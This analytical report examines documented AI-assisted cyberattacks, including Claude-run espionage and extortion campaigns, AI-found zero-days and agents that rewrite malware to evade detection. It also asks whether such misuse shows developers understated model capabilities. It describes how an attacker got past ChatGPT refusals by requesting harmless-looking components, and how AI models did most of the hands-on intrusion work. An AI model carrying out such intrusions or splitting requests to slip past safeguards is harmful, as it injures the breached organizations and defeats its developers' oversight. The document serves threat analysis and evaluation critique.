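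There is no evidence that he made any money. The logs contain no record of a successful sale or ransom, and *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed. With Claude's help he could break into companies, but he seems to have been much worse at profiting from the break-ins.

The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS Research considered at least a generation behind the best available models. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders know exactly which models an attacker used and can look up what Anthropic and OpenAI had concluded about them. Instead of paying for Claude, he copied the whole installation from a software developer whose server somebody had broken into two weeks earlier. He kept several other stolen installations in storage. Anyone at Anthropic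 who checked the developer's account history would have found months of harmless website design.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Most of what is known about attacks by skilled groups still comes from AI developers. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several cyber operations in detail. Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show what ordinary misuse looks like.

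The attackers in the most serious espionage case, GTG-20006, were probably Russian state hackers. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. They targeted Ukrainian officials, European ministries and makers of drone components. They used Claude at every stage of their operations, though a person still chose each target. They also built a system in which AI agents tested their malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it.

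Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the group had targeted, including some it had only scouted or planned to attack. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20, confusing targets with victims as some coverage of GTG-1002 did. The confirmed thefts include email from at least eight organizations, over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. Outsiders can check one part of Anthropic's account against a report Microsoft had already published in July on how the group reached hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi suppliers.

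GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They mostly got in with stolen passwords and access keys. One member found some of these by downloading 1.8 million Android apps and searching them automatically. After breaking into one software provider, the group reached the data of about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another case, they used a single stolen token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic calls some of them advanced, but adds that operators often did not understand the systems they were in and left the details to the AI.

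Another criminal, GTG-50020, spoke Russian and had a history of attacking hotel booking and financial platforms. The attacker stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, hoping to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, then turned to the AI industry. There, the attacker first stole the keys that gave an AI vendor access to several developers' models, and later attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker tried but failed to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released.

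The last main case, GTG-50029, involved a French-speaking activist who worked alone and used stolen Claude access to run the attacks for a month. The activist went after 42 targets, mainly European political parties, think tanks, media outlets and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included around 140,000 records showing people's political opinions. The activist also built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name and published it on the dark web. Anthropic treats this as a case of AI turning a low-level activist into a serious threat, but it gives little evidence of what the person could have done without Claude.

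That weakness recurs throughout the report. Anthropic says in a heading that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and says it has tried to measure uplift by speed, scale and depth. Yet one of its main case studies is about a state espionage group, and another group included computing students, one of whom had worked at a security company. The cases show that small numbers of people did a great deal of work, but they are less convincing evidence that those people were unskilled. The OALABS logs are much better evidence on that point. Anthropic also says that people kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious breaches.

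Every cyber case in the report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. The only misuse of them in the report was one case of illicit distillation, in which someone copied a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Weaker models were therefore enough for all the damage described above. The absence of stronger models from these cases is harder to explain. Anthropic points to the safeguards on Mythos, and Kashif explains that Fable passes risky requests to Opus. But Anthropic announced Mythos only in April 2026, so attackers had little opportunity to misuse it in the first months of the period. Anthropic's statement also covers only what it detected, and the Mexican case suggests that an attack can continue for weeks before anyone stops it.

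### Zero-days that attackers found or exploited with AI

Nearly all of these attackers relied on stolen passwords, known flaws and careless configuration, but three cases involved flaws that were apparently new.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) announced the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that Google believed had been developed with AI. Several prominent criminals had planned to use it on a large scale. It let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. It did not think the model was Gemini and did not name another, so it was acting here as an outside investigator, even though it also develops models.

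The evidence that a model wrote the code is good, because the script was full of textbook-style explanations and contained a made-up severity score that looked official. The evidence that a model discovered the flaw is weaker. It rests mainly on the type of mistake, a contradiction in the program's logic that language models are good at finding and conventional scanning tools tend to miss. A person could have found it too and then asked a model to write the script. There is also no sign that a coding agent worked on its own, because Google had the finished exploit but no record of how the criminals made it.

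The plan seems to have failed. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors had probably interfered with that use. The vendor has since fixed the flaw.

Anthropic observed GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that probably worked from Changsha, as it searched for vulnerabilities. CyberScoop attributes the operation to two undergraduates, but Anthropic says only that two of the group's several operators were students. The group set up Claude to examine security products and network equipment around the clock, write exploits for possible flaws and test them on copies in a lab. One of these automated processes produced more than a dozen "possible zero day findings" in a month. In separate work on a major security product,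 the group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and confirmed them in its lab.

That is the strongest public evidence that attackers have used an AI agent to find zero-days, but it is evidence of research more than of successful attacks. The group targeted about 50 organizations and took data from at least two, an education company and a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also targeted government organizations in several countries, trying to exploit the kinds of equipment it had been studying. Anthropic does not say whether those attempts worked, or whether any of the group's break-ins used a zero-day. It says the hands-on intrusions used the results of the automated work in some cases and weak or stolen passwords in others. Outsiders cannot check the findings because Anthropic does not name the products.

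With Claude's help, the French-speaking activist developed and debugged an exploit for a "previously undocumented" flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it successfully on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic does not call the flaw a zero-day or say who first noticed it, but it fits the definition if WordPress's developers did not know about it. Anthropic also writes that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. This is consistent with the flaw being new, because a new flaw can belong to a familiar type.

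Google Threat Intelligence Group saw similar activity by other state hackers. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group used agents with Hexstrike, the tool package that critics of the GTG-1002 report had mentioned, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google does not report a successful break-in at either.

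### How the cases came to light

Two larger collections show misuse beyond the famous cases. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, roughly the ability to organize AI into a working operation, had replaced technical skill as what separated the most dangerous users from the rest. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, collected prompt logs that attackers had accidentally exposed from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It found that some attackers used the models to write malicious code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study had every level of skill and mostly used closed models, which run on their developers' servers.

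How a case is discovered also affects what kind of attacker it involves. Amazon, Gambit, OALABS and Talos all depended on attackers who had failed to protect their own files, and such attackers are likely to be less skilled than average. An AI developer can also see careful attackers who use its model, but outsiders then have to rely on its account for most of what happened. As a result, the cases below with clearly skilled attackers all come from Anthropic, while the best independent evidence concerns people of little or uncertain skill.

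| Who disclosed it | Attackers' skill | Case | AI used | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: Anthropic, 2025 | Skilled | Chinese group in Vietnam | Claude | Telecommunications companies and government databases apparently compromised |
| Developer: Anthropic, 2026 | Skilled | GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Claude | More than 20 organizations targeted; email taken from at least 8 |
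| Developer: Anthropic, 2026 | Skilled, some still students | GTG-10007, zero-day research and espionage | Claude | About 50 organizations targeted; at least 3 compromised |
| Developer: Anthropic, 2026 | Experienced criminal | GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | Claude | Access keys stolen from 1 AI vendor; about 30 AI companies attacked later |
| Developer: Anthropic, 2026 | Mixed | GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | Several companies breached, exposing data from many of their customers |
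| Developer: Anthropic, 2025 | Unclear | GTG-2002, extortion | Claude Code | At least 17 organizations "potentially" affected |
| Developer: Anthropic, 2026 | Unclear | GTG-50029, political activist | Claude | 42 targets; at least 14 breached |
| Developer: Anthropic, 2025 | Unskilled | British ransomware seller | Claude | Kits on sale; no attacks reported |
| Outside team: Google Threat Intelligence Group | Unclear | Criminals with a zero-day exploit | Unnamed model, probably not Gemini | No known victims |
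| Outside team: Gambit Security, partly confirmed by Anthropic | Unclear | Mexican government | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 | 9 public bodies, according to Gambit; 2 deny a breach |
| Outside team: AWS | Low to medium | FortiGate firewalls | At least two unnamed services | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries |
| Outside team: OALABS Research | Unskilled | The 14 companies | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex | At least 14 companies breached; no known profit |

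## The argument that misuse revealed capability the developers had ruled out

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, it wrote in the system card that the model appeared "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Just over six weeks later, the company disclosed that GTG-1002 had used Claude for most of the hands-on work in an espionage campaign. Anthropic had detected the campaign about two weeks before publishing the card. On the day of the disclosure, some readers online compared the two documents and concluded that Anthropic had underestimated its models.

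At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared unable to carry out a cyber operation mostly on its own.
2. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign, and people stepped in only at a few decision points. An operation like that is mostly autonomous.
3. The campaign took place before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the attackers used an older model.
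4. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was generally at least as good at hacking as the older models.
5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore carry out a mostly autonomous operation, and Anthropic's report was wrong on the day it came out.
6. Anthropic relies on similar tests to judge whether its models are dangerous. If they missed an ability this large, its other judgements are probably too low as well, and a future mistake could do far more harm.

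Nearly all of this argument concerns one sentence in one document. Its last step is the one that matters for safety, but it is also the least supported, because a single miss is weak evidence of how often the tests miss a capability.

Anthropic's wording helps the argument because a model that is unable to conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced" operations can do neither kind, so an attack that was mostly autonomous but technically crude would be enough to prove Anthropic wrong. But the argument is weakened by the fact that Anthropic attributed the sentence to "qualitative feedback from red teamers", the people it had asked to try out the model as an attacker would, and wrote only that their feedback "suggested" this. Its formal conclusion was the narrower one that current models could not yet substantially increase cyber catastrophes. Saying that Anthropic had ruled out autonomous operations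 overstates its claim, though a reader of the card could easily come away with that impression.

### How Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5

For the cyber tests, Anthropic gave the model a code editor, several terminals and a version of Linux with standard hacking tools. It watched for refusals and saw no sign that they had lowered the scores.

Anthropic and the security firm Irregular developed 23 private challenges, which they meant to be much harder than public ones and more like real attacks. In each challenge, the model has to find a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves it got in. According to Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*, some challenges test whether a model can find and exploit flaws, while others simulate attacks on a network. Each is scored for difficulty from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how complex the code is and how hard the exploit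 is to write, and 9 or more counts as Expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than any earlier Claude model, mostly because of gains on the Medium and Hard challenges, but it had almost no success at the Expert level.

Anthropic developed the cyber ranges with Carnegie Mellon University and considered them its most realistic test of autonomous attacks. Each range was a network of 25 to 50 machines, and the model had five attempts at it. An attempt succeeded if the model obtained at least one critical asset, roughly the standard a company would apply to a human team it had hired to break in. At least one Claude model succeeded in four of the ranges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also succeeded on a 30-machine network with flawed web server software, where every earlier model had failed. No model obtained anything in five more ranges.

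Anthropic took those five failures as a sign of "a critical gap" in the model's ability to run an operation mostly by itself from start to finish, and believed this gap significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. CyberScoop repeated the reassurance in its coverage of the release, so it also reached people who don't read system cards.

### What the tests could have missed

Anthropic warned in the card that letting the model process more text, use better scaffolds and make several attempts might already add up to "a sizable overhang" of untapped ability that existing tests do not fully capture.

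Anthropic's post *Building AI for cyber defenders* (3 October 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better with repeated attempts on CyberGym, a public benchmark built from flaws in real open-source software. With one attempt and a $2 spending limit, the model reproduced 28.9% of the known flaws. With 30 attempts, at a total cost of about $45 per task, it reproduced 66.7%. It found previously unknown flaws in 5% of projects with one attempt and in over 33% with 30. Anthropic explained that repeated attempts better reflect how a motivated attacker behaves, and that they had produced impressive results even from models several generations older. Yet the scores it published for the 23 private challenges are averages over single attempts.

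The model might have failed the Expert challenges however many times it tried. If it had an independent 5% chance of finding a new flaw on every attempt at every project, it would find one in about 79% of projects within 30 attempts (1 − 0.95³⁰). Anthropic's figure was less than half of that, so some projects were probably much harder than others, and repetition helped little on the hardest.

The lack of a scaffold is a more serious problem. The Carnegie Mellon ranges come from research on Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general instructions into the specific commands an attack needs. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* reports that models using Incalmo fully compromised five of ten networks and partially compromised four more, but failed almost completely without it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it replaced Incalmo with an ordinary command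 line, on the grounds that models had improved. This made the test stricter for the model but less realistic about what an attacker could do with it, because GTG-1002 had built its own scaffold. The five unbreached ranges are therefore weak evidence about what the model could do for attackers willing to build one.

The campaign conflicts with Anthropic's summary of the range results, but not clearly with the results themselves. Claude models got something valuable out of four of nine ranges, and GTG-1002 broke into perhaps four of its roughly 30 targets. In both settings, Claude failed more often than it succeeded but succeeded often enough to be useful to an attacker, so someone who had seen only the scores might not have been very surprised by the campaign.

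### What Anthropic had concluded about Claude Opus 4.1

The attack cited in this argument used an older model, but the statement it is compared with is about a newer one, so it matters what Anthropic had concluded about the older model. Anthropic has not said which model the attackers used. A natural guess is Claude Opus 4.1, released in August as its most capable model, but it could also have been Claude Sonnet 4 or another model.

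Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 contains very little about hacking. Anthropic considered the model an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4, so its policy did not require new tests. The tests it chose to run were all automated, with no expert red-teaming or new government testing. Anthropic ran only some of its cyber tests because the policy had no formal cyber threshold. The only detailed cyber result is from Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions. With 30 attempts at each puzzle, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35, and Claude Opus 4 solved 16.

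Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.1 was below the ASL-4 level in every area it had tested, including cyber. It described the cyber danger at ASL-4 as that of a model letting a state with few resources operate like one of the world's best hacking groups. The lesser danger it described at ASL-3 included "significant parallelization by elite actors". That phrase fits a state group using Claude to attack several targets at once fairly well, and Anthropic did not claim that the model fell short of it.

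This system card therefore does not support the charge that Anthropic had ruled out the capability. If the attackers used Claude Opus 4.1, a fairer complaint is that Anthropic had hardly checked for it, which its policy allowed.

Anthropic relied instead on its fuller assessment of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. Irregular had tested those models too, and its *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that they consistently found weaknesses earlier models had missed, and that Claude Opus 4 was much more likely than its predecessors to complete a complex chain of attacks. But both models struggled to keep to a coherent plan when they met unexpected obstacles, and their understanding of network infrastructure was limited. A few months later, a Claude model that probably belonged to the same generation mapped a victim's entire internal network. The attackers' scaffold, which tracked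 each attack, may have made up for the poor planning, and their scanning tools may have made up for some of the limited understanding of networks.

### What Anthropic knew when it published the card

The order of events is the most awkward part of the story for Anthropic.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic identifies the extortion operation it later labels GTG-2002 |
| August | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.1 and publishes its report on GTG-2002 |
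| Mid-September | Anthropic detects the GTG-1002 campaign and starts a ten-day investigation |
| 29 September | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its system card |
| 3 October | Anthropic declares an "inflection point" in cybersecurity |
| 13 November | Anthropic discloses the GTG-1002 campaign |

If "mid-September" means about the 15th, the ten days ended around the 25th, a few days before the card came out. Some people at Anthropic must have known by then that state hackers were running attacks through Claude Code. They had probably seen how much of the work Claude was doing, since they could watch the requests arrive.

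The rest is inference, because Anthropic has not said when it arrived at the 80–90% estimate, or whether the people who wrote the cyber section of the card knew about the investigation. A threat intelligence team handled the case, and a different team tests models for dangerous abilities. The two teams do share information, since the testing team's 3 October post cites two misuse cases that the company's safeguards staff had found. But Anthropic had already published both cases in August, so citing them does not show that the testers knew about GTG-1002.

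Perhaps the people who wrote the card had not heard of the campaign. In that case, Anthropic's best evidence about what its models could do never reached the people responsible for judging them, which would be more a failure of organization than of testing. Or they may have known about the campaign but decided it was not "mostly-autonomous" because people approved each important step. That would clear them of carelessness, but in November the company described the same campaign as carried out largely without human intervention. It would therefore have applied a much looser standard for autonomy to the attack than to the model. The worst possibility is that they knew, saw the conflict and left the sentence in. No public evidence supports this explanation over the other two.

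Anthropic could also have corrected the impression when it disclosed the campaign, but it did not mention what it had written about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in either the online summary or the full report. A sentence explaining how the two statements fit together would have answered much of the criticism.

### Anthropic's "inflection point"

Four days after the card came out, Anthropic wrote that AI models were "now useful for cybersecurity tasks in practice, not just theory" and that it believed cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point". Its evidence included a US government competition in which teams had used language models to find unknown flaws in real software, and cases where criminals and spies had used Claude to expand their operations.

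The post is consistent with the card, because a model can be very useful to hackers without being able to run an operation alone. But it supports the argument's method of inferring capability from misuse. Anthropic treated cases of misuse, alongside test scores, as evidence of what its models could do, and it drew a more alarming conclusion from the two together than it had drawn in the card. The company would therefore find it hard to argue that attacks are irrelevant to judging capability.

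Anthropic returned to the inflection point when it disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign. It wrote that its tests had shown cyber capabilities "doubling in six months", and that although it had expected them to develop, it was struck by "how quickly they have done so at scale". It also said the attackers had depended on models that could follow complex instructions, act in long loops with little supervision and use many kinds of software, abilities it thought had been absent or much less developed a year earlier.

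Critics can fairly read this as an admission of surprise, but the claimed doubling is less impressive than it sounds. It probably refers to Cybench, where the success rate with ten attempts rose from 35.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February to 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is a large gain on one set of puzzles, but a success rate of 76.5% cannot double again, and nobody knows how much more danger from real attackers a given gain on Cybench represents.

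Anthropic later acknowledged a related problem with a different measure of risk, the number of techniques an attacker uses. In June 2026, it wrote that GTG-1002 had used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's public catalogue, about as many as attackers it rated as medium risk. The group differed from those attackers in having AI chain the steps together and decide what to do next, and the catalogue had no entry for that. A test that scores a model on separate hacking puzzles could have a similar flaw, because it measures how hard a problem the model can solve but misses how many easy ones it can string together.

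### The reply that simple attacks are enough

Some readers replied that Anthropic's statement might well have been true but was not reassuring. Even if Claude could not match the best human hackers, ordinary scanners and password crackers are not very hard to use, and many organizations are vulnerable to them. A model that can run these tools competently can do real damage without advanced skill.

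An attacker may profit more from using a model for phishing than for making hacking tools. The model could look up a company's head of IT and then write to employees in that person's name, asking for their passwords. Such an email might be a greater threat than a hacking tool, but a report that Claude could write a convincing one would attract much less attention than a report that it could hack.

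This reply weakens Anthropic's reassurance. Anthropic said it designed the private challenges to measure the most substantial risks, so the tests could have worked as intended and still given little warning of many simple attacks. Most of the attacks that came to light in 2026 were simple.

But the reply also weakens the original argument. If simple operations are enough to cause harm, an attack can be harmful without revealing any ability that the tests missed. It may only show that somebody used abilities that were already well known, perhaps ones that models had possessed for a year or more. The mistake would then be in what Anthropic chose to worry about, and better measurements of expert skill would not fix it.

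### Who else has made the argument

Few people seem to have published the full argument that the attack showed the system card was mistaken, and that developers' judgements should therefore be distrusted in general. Most analysts of the campaign treated it as news about AI and hacking and did not check what Anthropic had written about its models.

*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, comes closest to making this argument. It notes that recent evaluations had found only limited ability to attack autonomously, and that researchers had demonstrated multistage attacks only on cyber ranges. It would therefore be a significant step if Claude had now carried one out against well-defended targets. But the memo is inconsistent about the targets, since it later says the AI exploited gaps such as unpatched systems and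 default passwords, which well-defended organizations should not have. IAPS also does not accuse Anthropic of a mistake. It stresses that Claude Code could not have run the campaign without the attackers' custom scaffold, and it recommends that evaluators test models with offensive scaffolds under realistic conditions.

AI Risk Explorer considers the attack consistent with the test results. It treats rising scores on cyber ranges, including those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as part of the explanation for how the campaign became possible. Sevan Hayrapet of 0labs, one of the experts it quotes, thinks the immediate benefit to a well-resourced state group was marginal and that the real uplift may come when weaker groups get the same methods.

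Before the campaign, some critics had worried that cyber evaluations overstated the danger. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025) criticizes research effort spent on capabilities that never became practical threats. It proposes that evaluators consider how attackers operate and how much harm they could do, as well as what a model can do technically. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly recommends measuring uplift. Both support the idea that test scores are a poor guide to real danger, but neither implies that the scores are always too low.

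Tests provide better evidence than misuse of a general tendency to underestimate AI cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. These errors were about the speed of progress, though, and a tester who underestimates future models may still assess current ones correctly.

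There has been much less reason to make this argument against OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex played a part in the breaches of 14 companies, but Claude did almost all the work. Google found criminals with a zero-day exploit but did not believe that Gemini had written it. In the most important recent case, OpenAI raised the rating of its own model. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that within a month the company considered the model to have reached that level.

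## The developers' reply that misuse and capability thresholds are different things

No developer is known to have replied directly. Anthropic has written a good deal about misuse since November 2025, but it is not known to have addressed how the GTG-1002 campaign fits with the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developers' argument has to be pieced together from their safety frameworks, system cards and threat reports, which they mostly wrote for other purposes.

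On the day of the disclosure, baybar was among those who accused Anthropic of underestimating its models, in *baybar's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The closest thing to an answer came from a member of the public, who commented in the thread that the cyber entry in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seemed to be about attacks more sophisticated than this one, but also found the entry "very vague". The developers' own documents contain a broader version of that defence.

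### Crime and catastrophe

Developers wrote their safety frameworks to prevent catastrophes. None of the known attacks with AI coding agents comes close to the harm that OpenAI and Google call severe, or to the catastrophes that Anthropic considered when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can therefore acknowledge that criminals used its model to rob people and still maintain that the model is below the threshold.

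The developers' reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks every theft disproves a determination that a model is below a threshold. It is less convincing as a general defence, because some thresholds, such as OpenAI's High, depend on what a model can do rather than on the damage so far. An attack with few victims could reveal an ability that would do enormous harm if someone else used it.

Anthropic also can't dismiss small attacks just because they are small, since one of the threat models in its system card was a dramatic increase in the number of lower-consequence attacks, such as ransomware against small firms. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described how such an increase could happen. Autonomous AI reduces the skill and labour that each attack requires but leaves the possible profit about the same, which "makes previously marginal targets viable" and encourages attackers to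 run many operations with little attention to each.

Anthropic has not shown that the number of attacks has in fact risen dramatically, and a selection of notable cases can't settle the question.

### OpenAI's claim that attackers gained nothing new

The developers' second argument is that attackers used their models to do familiar things faster. OpenAI has stated this most plainly. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the company wrote that it had found no evidence of new tactics or that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities". On its website, OpenAI said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". *Evolution, not revolution*, a news report on the findings, quotes Michael Flossman, the head of OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, as saying that every case had involved "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities".

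These statements are based on three hacking cases. In one, a Russian-speaking developer used several ChatGPT accounts to work on malware, including a program for controlling victims' computers remotely and tools for stealing passwords. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for components that looked harmless by themselves, such as code that reads the passwords saved in a browser. The developer probably assembled them elsewhere. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for routine tasks.

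Another case involved Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. Each account seemed to be used for a different narrow task, such as setting up a private network on a Windows server. The operators also drafted phishing emails and worked on ways to steal browser passwords. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in the campaign and could not confirm that the operators were North Korean.

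In the last case, operators of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to debug malware. Their activity overlapped with that of the group Volexity had identified as using language models, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. OpenAI considered them competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed the details of encrypting their malware's traffic, then used a single key that never changed. According to OpenAI, they mostly wanted the model to improve their language and speed up routine coding.

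OpenAI had reached much the same conclusion in June 2025 about ScopeCreep, a malware project whose author had used OpenAI's models to speed up development. OpenAI called the malware's abilities "not particularly novel" and noted that the author's use of the models had helped the company catch the project early.

These cases are decent evidence about people who asked a chatbot for code and text, but little evidence about coding agents. OpenAI specified that the Russian-speaking developer had not used its models to run any of the tools, whereas GTG-1002 had Claude run tools against live targets. OpenAI also judged novelty by whether attackers had obtained anything they could not have found in public sources. That is a reasonable test for information, but it ignores the labour a model can do for an attacker. An agent that broke into a hundred companies by itself, using only published techniques,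 would count as providing nothing new.

OpenAI also could not verify what the attackers did outside its platform. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that several of the banned accounts belonged to state-linked campaigns that seemed to be using more than one company's models. The Chinese-language phishing group, for instance, asked ChatGPT about further automation with the Chinese model DeepSeek. When attackers split their work like this, each developer can truthfully report that its model contributed little, but nobody sees how much the models helped in total.

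OpenAI's threat reports from 2026 do little to update the claim. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, cover scams, influence operations and apparent attempts to manipulate American officials and analysts. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, is about two Chinese propaganda campaigns. Neither report has a case study of a network break-in.

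The evidence has changed since OpenAI's statement of October 2025. In the OALABS logs, an amateur uses GPT-5.2-Codex alongside Claude. OpenAI wrote in its *Cybersecurity Action Plan* that attackers were using AI to automate reconnaissance, speed up malware development and avoid detection, and it has since rated its own models High and then Critical. The October 2025 statement may well have been true of the cases OpenAI had seen by then, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a description of what its models can do for attackers now.

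### What Google has reported about Gemini

Google's statements are harder to reconcile. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers had moved beyond "productivity gains" and were deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Three months later, it wrote that it had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Both can be true, since a new kind of malware may change very little. But altering the whole threat landscape is a very high bar, and a model could help attackers a great deal without meeting it.

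Most of the Gemini cases in the February report are mundane. APT41, a Chinese group, gave Gemini the instructions for open-source tools and asked it to explain them. APT42, an Iranian group, supplied a target's biography and asked Gemini to invent a persona the target might respond to. Another Chinese group, APT31, was more ambitious. It posed as a security researcher trying out the Hexstrike tool package and directed Gemini to analyse test results against specific American targets.

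Google also found malware, which it calls HONESTCUE, that requests code from Gemini and runs it in the memory of the victim's computer without saving it to disk. The request looks harmless out of context. Google thought the malware's author had limited skill and was probably still experimenting.

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing models as "expert-level force multipliers" for finding and exploiting flaws. It had examined PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap and swipe. Gemini's answers controlled the victim's device, whereas in the other Gemini cases described here, people mostly asked for advice, text or code. Google disabled the attackers' accounts and other assets, and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

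Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes a later report, from September, that a Chinese-linked espionage group tried to use Gemini to design a system that would examine a target, reason about what to do and carry out the scanning. Asking for help to build such a scaffold falls short of having Gemini run a campaign. Google's record therefore supports the claim of modest assistance better than Anthropic's does. However, it covers only what Google detected, and the most serious AI-assisted hacks in its reports, such as the criminals' zero-day exploit, may have involved other companies' models.

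### When speed is the danger

Anthropic has made the same argument about its own cases. In the GTG-1002 report, it wrote that the attackers' development work had focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". In a September 2026 report, it called the latest attacks "familiar" and said their economics had changed, even though the report includes an activist's exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarizes this argument in a subheading, "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

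But Anthropic's conclusion from the GTG-1002 case undermines this defence. It wrote that cyber capabilities "increasingly derive from orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation". If that is right, the attackers' use of ordinary tools does not show that the model lacked a dangerous ability, because the ability may be using those tools well, in the right order and on many targets at once. The developers' policies allow for this, since Anthropic's description of dangerous cyber capability covers a model that can "enhance or automate" sophisticated attacks, and OpenAI's High threshold also refers to automation.

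Speed can change what defenders are able to do. Security products recognize known malware, so attackers have to spend time rewriting a program each time a vendor learns to detect it. GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group, gave that job to AI agents. Programmers have always been able to rewrite malware, so no individual step was new, but Anthropic warned that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them. This kind of detection would then do little to slow them down.

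Google's September report describes a similar criminal case. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, an attacker took over an organization's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. The operation took less than six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that AI agents were creating "a scaled, faster adversary" and that criminals would favour attacks "faster than we can respond to".

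The developers are probably right that most of the known attacks involved no new technique, but they would also have to show that the added speed and scale gave attackers little uplift.

### The decisions people kept

Developers also point out that people stayed in charge, as they did in GTG-1002. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the attacks and reviewing the results. Developers argue that an operation with this much human involvement is not the autonomous attack that a threshold or a system card describes.

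Some of these decisions are much better evidence of the model's limits than others. A spy agency would want to choose its own targets even if it had a perfect hacking machine, so its choice of targets is no evidence of a weakness in the model. But GTG-1002's operators had to check the results because Claude made things up, which was a real limit on what the model could do alone.

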